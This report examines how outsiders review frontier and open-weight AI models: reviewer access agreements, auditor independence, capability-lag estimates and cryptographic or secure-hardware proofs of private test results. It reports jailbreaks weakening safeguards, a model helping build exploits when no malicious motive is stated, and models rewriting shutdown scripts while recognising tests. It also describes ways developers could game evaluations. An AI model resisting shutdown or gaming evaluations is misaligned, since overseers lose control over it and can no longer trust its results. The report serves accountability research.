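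This rule could matter for selective reporting that outsiders can't detect. Suppose an employee mentioned that a team had run a test for dangerous abilities three times and kept the lowest score. Apollo Research would need the test logs or OpenAI's confirmation before publishing this claim. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo Research could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited the conclusions.

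METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can choose what to investigate within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work. It may make the models safer, but it gives the public less of a check on the company.

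Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but considered the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI has described the agreements as a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

### What a weight release would need

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models closed, so if a late review finds a problem, either company can still restrict the model or add a safeguard. In its August report, for instance, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its automatic filters that it had missed for eleven months. A developer can close such a gap on its own servers, but once it has published a model's weights, it can use a late finding only for the next release.

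The table compares when each review took place and how much the developer could control what the public learned.

| Review | What the reviewers see | Timing | The developer's control over the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on gpt-oss | The planned method and early results from another model | Before the release | Had to approve publication |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic | The internal risk report | About three months after the mid-July models | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
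| METR on Anthropic's research | Internal data and staff interviews | Eleven weeks of work, mostly after the August report | Could redact non-public information, and cut most of the strongest evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour | During training, testing and internal use | Can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, selected tests and many transcripts | Six weeks from early December | Can request redactions, and bars results on internal-only models |

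Only the gpt-oss review was tied to a decision to publish weights, and METR had less evidence for that review than in its later work. Developers that publish the weights of their strongest models, such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, most need a thorough review before release. Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model in November at DeepSeek's request, but neither DeepSeek nor Z.ai has announced anything like the access that METR has at Anthropic.

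A thorough review also takes longer than most release schedules allow. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. A reviewer would need about 14 people to do in that time what two and a half people do in eleven weeks. Reviewing one model's hacking and biology skills is a smaller job than studying a whole company's research, so it might take fewer people. But a developer that wants such a review has to plan for it before announcing a release date.

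OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models would cause a problem for open-weight releases, because those models are normally internal-only until the day their weights come out. Under Transluce's terms, a reviewer who found a serious danger the week before release could tell OpenAI's management and the board's committee, but couldn't warn the public until the weights were out and the warning was useless. The ban makes more sense for a model that OpenAI never intends to release, since outsiders can't use it.

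The reasons behind a favourable verdict matter even more for an open model, so a reviewer should state which of them still hold when users control the model. If METR had judged a model's risk to be low because of good monitoring, that verdict would no longer hold once people could download the weights. A verdict based on the model's limited ability is more likely to hold after release, provided that the reviewer also tested a maliciously fine-tuned version.

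Most importantly, the review has to finish before the developer decides. A developer could promise not to publish the weights until the reviewer had delivered its report and the developer had responded publicly. The developer might object that a slow or overcautious reviewer could then hold up its business while rivals release similar models. A deadline for the reviewer would limit the delay, and the developer could keep the right to overrule the reviewer, provided that it published the reviewer's objection first. Even this weak rule would make a clear warning harder to ignore, but none of the late-2026 agreements includes it.

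### Money, access and a small pool of reviewers

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI. METR can afford to work without payment because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It does accept free model access and tokens from developers, and acknowledges that it uses them for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

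Evaluators funded by donations still depend on developers for access. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criteria fairly well, but it can't do this work unless developers give it access, and a developer that disliked its conclusions could decline to invite it back.

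Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

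METR's record counts against the stronger version of this criticism. It published harsh judgements of Anthropic's reports in May and October, the second while Anthropic still held a veto. But a company gives up much less by accepting criticism of a report than by cancelling a release. METR found the overall risk low both times, so nobody has yet seen how either side would behave if METR found it high just before an important launch.

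Accenture has more money and staff, but also more reason to keep Anthropic happy. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up evaluation work. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it set up a joint business group with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude. Because Accenture earns money when customers choose Claude, it is poorly placed to announce that Claude is unsafe. Anthropic accepts that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or report.

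There are also few qualified reviewers. METR has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI this year, SecureBio tested gpt-oss and now evaluates for Anthropic, and Apollo Research tested Inkling before joining OpenAI's programme. Anthropic's August risk report alone runs to 186 pages. Demand will soon grow because six large companies have told the White House they will hire outside auditors by the end of December.

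Concentrating so much confidential material in a few small organisations also creates a security risk. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer can reduce this risk for an open-weight model awaiting release by having reviewers work on the developer's machines, as OpenAI does with its embedded assessors.

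### Proposals for accredited auditors

Financial auditors need a licence and have to follow common standards, so a company can't just pick a friendly expert to approve its accounts. Several groups want something similar for AI. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, develops standards for auditing advanced AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI assurance levels", which describe how much confidence an audit should give. At the lowest level, auditors have limited access and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the highest, they can rule out deliberate deception, which governments might require before relying on an audit to enforce a treaty. The paper recommends the lowest level as a starting point for all frontier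 developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

A scale like this would let readers compare reviews that companies now describe with the same vague word, "independent". AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, serves a similar but more limited purpose, and Transluce plans to use it to document its conditions at OpenAI.

Accreditation would add a body that decides who is qualified and can remove auditors who do poor work, but it wouldn't by itself fix the problem of developers paying their own auditors. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied licensed auditors who checked factories for pollution. Under the normal system, each factory chose and paid its auditor, and auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. The researchers assigned auditors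 to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories cut their pollution. AI evaluators depend more on their reputation than the auditors in Gujarat did, but the results are a good reason not to let developers choose and pay their own evaluators.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, doubts that AI companies are ready for audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that auditors need clear claims to check and agreed methods for checking them, and that neither exists for the risk of losing control of AI. She wants companies to make more of the evidence public, because other researchers can't study it to develop better methods if auditors rely on private judgement. The redactions in METR's November assessment, which she and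 her colleagues could answer only partly in public, illustrate her concern.

Her objection applies less to some of the questions that matter before a weight release. An auditor with access to the logs could establish whether the developer tested the same version it plans to publish, how many times it ran each test, when it set the threshold, and whether it compared the model with the strongest open one available. This wouldn't require a mature science of AI risk or publishing any dangerous questions. It is harder to judge whether the tests were good enough. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, now head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. When a developer publishes weights, other specialists can repeat at least some of those tests on the same model.

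## What outsiders can test once the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test the model without asking permission. They can measure what it can do, attack its built-in safeguards and train copies of it for harmful work, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They also test the same file that everyone else downloads, so a special version like the one Meta entered on Chatbot Arena can't distort their results.

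Published weights contain no record of how the developer decided to release them. Suppose outsiders later find that a model can write working attacks. They can't tell from the weights whether the developer missed this ability or found it and published anyway. They also can't tell which tests the developer ran, how often it ran them, or what score would have stopped the release.

Outside tests are better at refuting a claim of safety than at confirming one. If a university team fine-tunes gpt-oss-120b and gets much higher scores than OpenAI did on the same tests, OpenAI underestimated the model. Lower scores may only mean that the team had less data and skill than OpenAI's staff.

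### Too late for one release, in time for the next

Outsiders normally begin these tests when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 within nine days of its release, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The US government's CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the release, and published it on 17 July.

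Publishing the results of a test can take much longer than running it. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months because leaders at the Commerce Department were indecisive. Other dangers are found only when someone thinks of a new test. Two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Epoch AI used the model to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

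Developers can use what outsiders find after a release when they decide whether to release their next model's weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, compares a new model's biology scores with those of 12 open models, including GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss-120b. If outsiders show that one of those models is more dangerous than its developer thought, that changes how the new model's scores should be interpreted.

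A rule that judges a new model only against those already published has the wrong effect. The more dangerous the published models turn out to be, the less risk a new one seems to add, so evidence that one release is dangerous makes the next easier to justify. Test results that arrive after release are more useful to a developer with a fixed risk limit, which can learn from them that its own tests were too weak.

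### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It used a compressed version that Z.ai appears to serve to customers. To check that it had set the model up correctly, it first reproduced two scores Z.ai had published, one in science and one in mathematics.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The table gives percentage scores from four of CAISI's tests.

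| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

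GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on the science questions, which are public, but scored 19 points lower on PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI found the model significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6. The public questions may have leaked into GLM-5.2's training data, but the gap between its results on the two tests doesn't prove this, because the tests also measure different skills.

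In CAISI's tests of its safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked it to build attacks without stating a malicious purpose. An attacker who leaves out the motive could therefore get help without a jailbreak. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail.

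Z.ai released the model without publishing any results of its own on hacking or safeguards, so CAISI had no claims to check in the areas that matter most in deciding whether to publish weights.

CAISI also didn't use the main advantage of having the weights, which is being able to modify the model. It left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place and did no malicious fine-tuning, so it tested the model as published rather than the most harmful version an attacker could make. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

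### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, early enough for Moonshot to take it into account. The two government institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

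Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same assessment. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

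With one success in ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Even so, the institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access. A developer that had set its capability threshold at that ability would have had to withhold the weights.

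TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. The assessment contained no recommendation about the release, but it shows that government testers can produce useful results within a week, before the weights are out, if the developer first offers the model through its own service.

### How to measure a lag in months

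Testers often summarise such results as the number of months by which open models trail closed ones. The basic calculation, which yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, sets out for one index of model ability, is:

lag = *D* − *T*

Here *D* is the open model's release date, and *T* is the date on which a closed model first reached the same score. If an open model released in June matches a score that a closed model first reached in February, the lag is four months.

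The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made this kind of comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from tasks for a technically minded novice to tasks that require an expert. It also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones". AISI concluded that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

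AISI sees the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

CAISI combines many tests into one rating before it compares dates. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is:

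*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))

*θ* is the model's ability and *δ* the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI converts ability into points, and a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its spring results, GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

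### What can distort the lag

The answer depends heavily on the test. Estimates for GLM-5.2 alone range from about three to seven months:

| Measure | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Hacking tests, CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Overall ability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
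| Simulated network attack, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Open models appear further behind closed ones when the benchmark questions are private. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models took to match closed models' scores. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers of open models may be training towards the public tests, or failing to remove the test questions from the training data.

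Other errors make open models look further behind than they are. Testers who use a private benchmark often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to reach a given score early by luck. AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated open models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

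Models compared at equal computing effort can also differ in price. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's. Extra attempts matter when a single success is enough, but they don't help with a step the model can't do at all.

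The lag also measures how long ago closed models were at the level of today's open models, rather than how long open models will take to match today's closed ones. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By October, GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview on some tests, but Barry still put the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months. For overall ability, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months since January.

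There is less evidence that the gap is closing. AISI's figures for 2025 come from internal tests that it has not published in detail, and its two ranges overlap. On general benchmarks, the LessWrong analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released 0813, an updated version of V4 Pro, on 13 August 2026. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published an outside assessment of it in late November. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek could not review, change or veto the findings.

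These terms are stricter than those METR accepted for gpt-oss, which required OpenAI's approval before publication. But DeepSeek still chose and paid its assessor, Concordia AI, which also works with a competitor, Z.ai. Three of the assessment's five authors contributed to the two organisations' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, and the comparison included Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

The 84-page assessment covers 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen measured what the model can do, 13 how it tends to behave, and seven how well it resists attacks.

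| Risk area | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit flaws, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests, and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemistry | Has substantial knowledge, but doesn't match the strongest models tested |
| Harmful manipulation | Manipulates less subtly than its predecessor, and avoids harmful persuasion more often, though still less often than other models |
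| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods |

Concordia AI found that the model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. That comparison describes the situation in November. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after DeepSeek released version 0813, so the assessment can't show exactly how much risk DeepSeek's model added at release.

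When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, but people who run the weights themselves may not use any.

Concordia AI tested the model only through an API, even though the model is open-weight. It could switch the additional guardrails on and off, but it did not alter the weights, so it ran none of the malicious fine-tuning tests that its own framework calls for. The jailbreak results show how easily prompts can bypass the safeguards, but not what an attacker could train the model to do.

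The model rewrote its shutdown script 40% of the time without guardrails. This rate is a particularly uncertain guide to normal use, because Concordia AI found that the model often recognised this type of test as an evaluation. The rate in normal use could be higher or lower.

Fangcun AI, another Beijing group, ran into the same difficulty in a smaller study of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It tested the model through the public API, with no money or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported the results 11 days after the model's release. The model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun AI also noticed that the model often seemed to recognise the tests.

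Outside criticism of one version may help a developer improve the next. In May, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine found that the safeguards in the April version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro were brittle (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). Concordia AI judged the August version substantially safer, although nothing published shows that DeepSeek made the changes because of the earlier tests. Tencent, by contrast, had Fangcun AI and the safety company Alice test its Hy4 model before release, according to Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*.

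### Auditing a developer's earlier claim

CAISI's evaluation of the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how an outside score can serve as an audit. CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, which confirmed that it was running the model properly. It then tested the model on benchmarks, some of them private, that it had committed to before seeing any results.

V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old, on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but it performed more like GPT-5, then about eight months old, on CAISI's tests. DeepSeek's scores could all be accurate and still make the model look better than it was, because the company chose which ones to publish. DeepSeek made a more modest claim in its technical paper, which put the model 3 to 6 months behind the leaders, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek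 V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

The developer in that case had a reason to make its model look strong, whereas a developer deciding whether to release weights has a reason to make dangerous abilities look weak. Outsiders could use the same method to check whether the private test results understated those abilities. They wouldn't need the private questions if the developer published its model's score alongside that of a model anyone can download.

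Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored 25% on a private hacking test, below the developer's 50% threshold, and that GLM-5.2 scored 40% on the same test. After the release, outsiders run both models on their own hacking tests and rate the new one 100 points higher than GLM-5.2 on CAISI's scale. A 100-point lead multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. GLM-5.2's odds on the private test were 40 to 60, so the new model's should be about 71 to 60, or a score of 54%.

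That is more than twice the reported score and above the threshold. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the private tasks are equally difficult and that both sets of tests measure the same skill. But such a large difference would give outsiders reason to ask whether the developer tested an earlier version, left the refusals in place or gave the model too little time.

If the developer had announced only that the model was below its threshold, outsiders could still measure the model's lead over GLM-5.2 but would have no private score to compare it with. Thinking Machines Lab's card for Inkling has this problem because it describes the results for dangerous abilities only in words. OpenAI published scores for gpt-oss and rival open models, so outsiders can make the comparison, although they still don't know the threshold.

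## Proving a private test result without publishing the test

A developer could give readers evidence of a private test result while keeping the questions secret. It can publish a commitment, which fixes the model, the test and the pass mark in advance. It can run the test on secure hardware, which signs a record of what it ran. Or it can produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a particular model gave a particular result without revealing the model.

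### Commitments

A developer can hash the parts of a test, as Anthropic did with its descriptions of unfixed software flaws. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single weight gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before testing, the developer hashes the weights, the questions, the scoring code and the threshold.
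2. It publishes the hashes, with the date, in a place where it can't edit them later.
3. It runs the test and announces the result.
4. It gives the original files to an auditor, or publishes those that aren't dangerous.
5. Whoever receives the files hashes them again and compares the codes.

The threshold has so few possible values that someone could guess it from its hash. If a developer published the hash of "60%", anyone could hash every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The developer therefore adds a long random number to the text before hashing it, and reveals that number later. Cryptographers call the result a commitment. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a commitment must be hiding, so that the hash reveals nothing about the content, and binding, so that the developer can't later claim it stood for something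 else.

Commitments take very little computation. At one gigabyte per second, a computer would need about 25 minutes to hash the 1,500 gigabytes of GLM-5.3. Readers don't have to trust the developer about what it committed to or, if someone else keeps the record, about when it made the commitment.

Before testing gpt-oss, OpenAI could have published a hash of the thresholds it kept private. If it had then shown METR the thresholds after testing, METR could have checked them against the hash to confirm that they hadn't changed, without making them public. *Evaluation Cards* asks developers to report whether they have published such hashes for plans they keep private.

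A commitment doesn't prove that the developer ran the test, that the model got the reported score, or that the developer committed before it knew the result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that AI experiments are so easy to repeat that researchers may be tempted to run one first and register it afterwards. Its template requires them to declare that they haven't started collecting data, but they could declare this falsely.

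The timing of the commitment also matters. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines a certification procedure in which a company sees the audit data before it commits to a model. The company could therefore train a model to pass the audit and commit to that one. An outside tester can prevent this by keeping its questions secret until the developer has committed to the weights. This safeguard isn't available when the developer wrote the test itself.

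### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a secure enclave, which shields it from the rest of the machine. Irregular explains, in introducing a white paper it wrote with Anthropic, that not even the operating system or the cloud company's administrators can see inside. The processor also holds a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract, and uses it to sign a statement of which software it has loaded, a process called attestation.

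Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system for running safety tests this way:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image, creates an encryption key and signs a statement identifying both.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature with the hardware vendor's public key, and check that the image is the one they agreed on.
3. The developer encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the questions and scoring code, so that only the enclave can read them.
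4. The enclave decrypts everything, hashes it and runs the test in a separate compartment, where malicious code can't tamper with the record.
5. The enclave signs a statement that links the hashes to a single overall score, and publishes it in a public log.

The auditor tests the model without seeing its weights. The developer never sees the questions, so a biosecurity group could test a model without giving its developer hazardous material or a chance to train on the questions.

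The prototype was slow because its enclaves had no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters at 1.8 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues report that it cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but by their own prices that ratio is for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

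Newer hardware has removed most of this overhead. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, with GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters. The model ran on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs in secure mode. Ordinary use took about 7% longer than without the protection, and tests that also recorded the model's internal activity took about a third longer. McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote for Tinfoil, which sells the platform used in the trial.

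Google DeepMind has tried the method on a closed model. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August that outside evaluators had tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights, while Google couldn't see their prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the evaluators as AVERI, the auditing institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied the software that coordinated the work. It had also taken part in a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK institute, but that trial used only public material, including the old GPT-2 model. The 2026 pilot protected real secrets, although Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller and older models.

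Anyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the company that made the hardware. Researchers have broken enclaves by observing side effects of a computation and by tampering with how the machine addresses its memory. In the Google pilot, the evaluators also relied on Google's cloud and its confidential-computing software. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware, so that readers can choose which signature to believe. But breaking any one of those enclaves would then be enough to leak the secrets inside. For an open-weight release, a leak of the original weights would matter little, because they will soon be public. The test questions and any version of the model trained to cause harm would need much more protection.

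The signed statement also covers only what happened inside the enclave. In a hacking test, the computers under attack would have to be inside it too, or the statement couldn't show whether the attack had worked.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, it could show that the model behind one cryptographic commitment scored 43% on the test behind another. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) applied the idea to benchmarks. Its proofs showed that a developer had weights that achieved the claimed score, and revealed only the model's general design.

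To make a proof, the developer runs the model, records every intermediate number and commits to the whole record. Each number has to follow from earlier ones according to known equations. Checking every equation would take about as long as running the model, so the proof system combines them into polynomials and checks these at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the checker picks a point at random from *N* values, then:

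chance that a false polynomial passes ≤ *d* / *N*

The chance of error is negligible because *N* is so large. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), it is about 1 in 10^31 for each round of checking. The random points come from hashing the proof so far, so the developer can't simply choose convenient ones, and anyone can check the finished proof later. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the developer must also mask the numbers it reveals.

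Such proofs used to be very slow. zkLLM, a 2024 system, needs 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Two systems from autumn 2026, Sable and FlashProve, are faster and handle much larger models. Sable proves whole replies. Anthropic and academic partners built FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents as a way to prove that a response came from a particular model. The table's FlashProve figures come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

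| System | Largest model | Time to prove | Time to check | What the proof hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 93 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | Neither the weights nor the prompts |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds | The weights |

FlashProve also takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, which it does once per model. Per GPU, it is 72 to 94 times slower than running the same model normally.

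Neither system yet proves a score on hidden questions. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) doesn't either, because it proves a model's result on a set of evaluation texts but leaves the texts public. FlashProve proves a reply to someone who already knows the prompt and, by Solberg's account, normally checks only one token of the reply. To hide the test, a developer would have to include the questions and the marking in the proof. If another AI model did the marking, the developer would have to prove that model's work too.

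The computing for a written test would be affordable. At Sable's speed and price, proving 500 answers of 4,096 tokens each would take one GPU about 13 hours and cost $32. Hacking tests are much harder to prove, because an attempt can last for hours. The longest text Solberg reports proving is 16,384 tokens, and FlashProve works on 1,024 tokens at a time. A proof of the model's calculations also doesn't show whether the target computer behaved as the developer reports.

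These proofs also need exact whole-number arithmetic, but GPUs normally round fractions in ways that vary from run to run, so the developer has to prove the result for a whole-number version of the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the original 86% of the time. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that such proofs apply only to a substitute for the model people use. This objection is less serious for open weights, because anyone can convert the published file in the same way and compare the two versions. On two other Qwen models, the conversion changed scores on two standard benchmarks by less than 2 points, which would matter only if a model was close to its threshold.

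Song proposes checking the original model instead, by proving that a random sample of its calculations is correct within a tolerance for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could replace almost half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That may be acceptable if the worry is a provider secretly using a cheaper model to save money. But a developer that wanted a low danger score could do the full computation and change only the letter of each multiple-choice answer. Song says the system does not protect against small changes like these.

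With a full proof, readers don't have to trust the developer or a chipmaker, but they still have to trust the mathematics and the software. Anthropic's team used a computer proof assistant to prove FlashProve's protocol correct, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match.

### A protocol for an open-weight release

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to release a model's weights only if it scores below 50% on a biology test after malicious fine-tuning. An outside biosecurity group keeps the questions private. The protocol for proving the result uses a secure enclave because zero-knowledge systems can't yet perform every step.

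1. **Register the plan.** The developer posts commitments to the threshold, the fine-tuning method and the number of runs in a public log. The biosecurity group posts commitments to its questions and scoring code.
2. **Fix the model.** The developer posts the hash of the exact file it plans to publish. This hash needs no added random number, because nobody could guess the file.
3. **Make the harmful copy.** An enclave loads the file and fine-tunes it with the registered method. It then signs a statement that links the original file's hash to a commitment to the altered weights.
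4. **Test both versions.** The enclave posts an entry before each run, and afterwards posts the signed score or an error report.
5. **Decide.** The developer reveals the threshold and the random number behind it, and announces its decision. An auditor inspects the remaining files in private.
6. **Publish.** Anyone who downloads the weights can hash them and compare the code with the one from step 2.

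Suppose the developer's limit is 50%. The original model scores 12% and the harmful copy 46%, so the developer publishes the weights. A reader can then confirm that the downloaded file is the one the enclave tested and that the developer set the limit beforehand.

Nobody can check the 46% by downloading the model, because the harmful copy has to stay private. Fine-tuning also gives that copy a completely different hash, so even someone with both files couldn't use the hashes to show that one came from the other. Without the signed statement in step 3, the developer could make its "worst case" from a much weaker model and commit to that.

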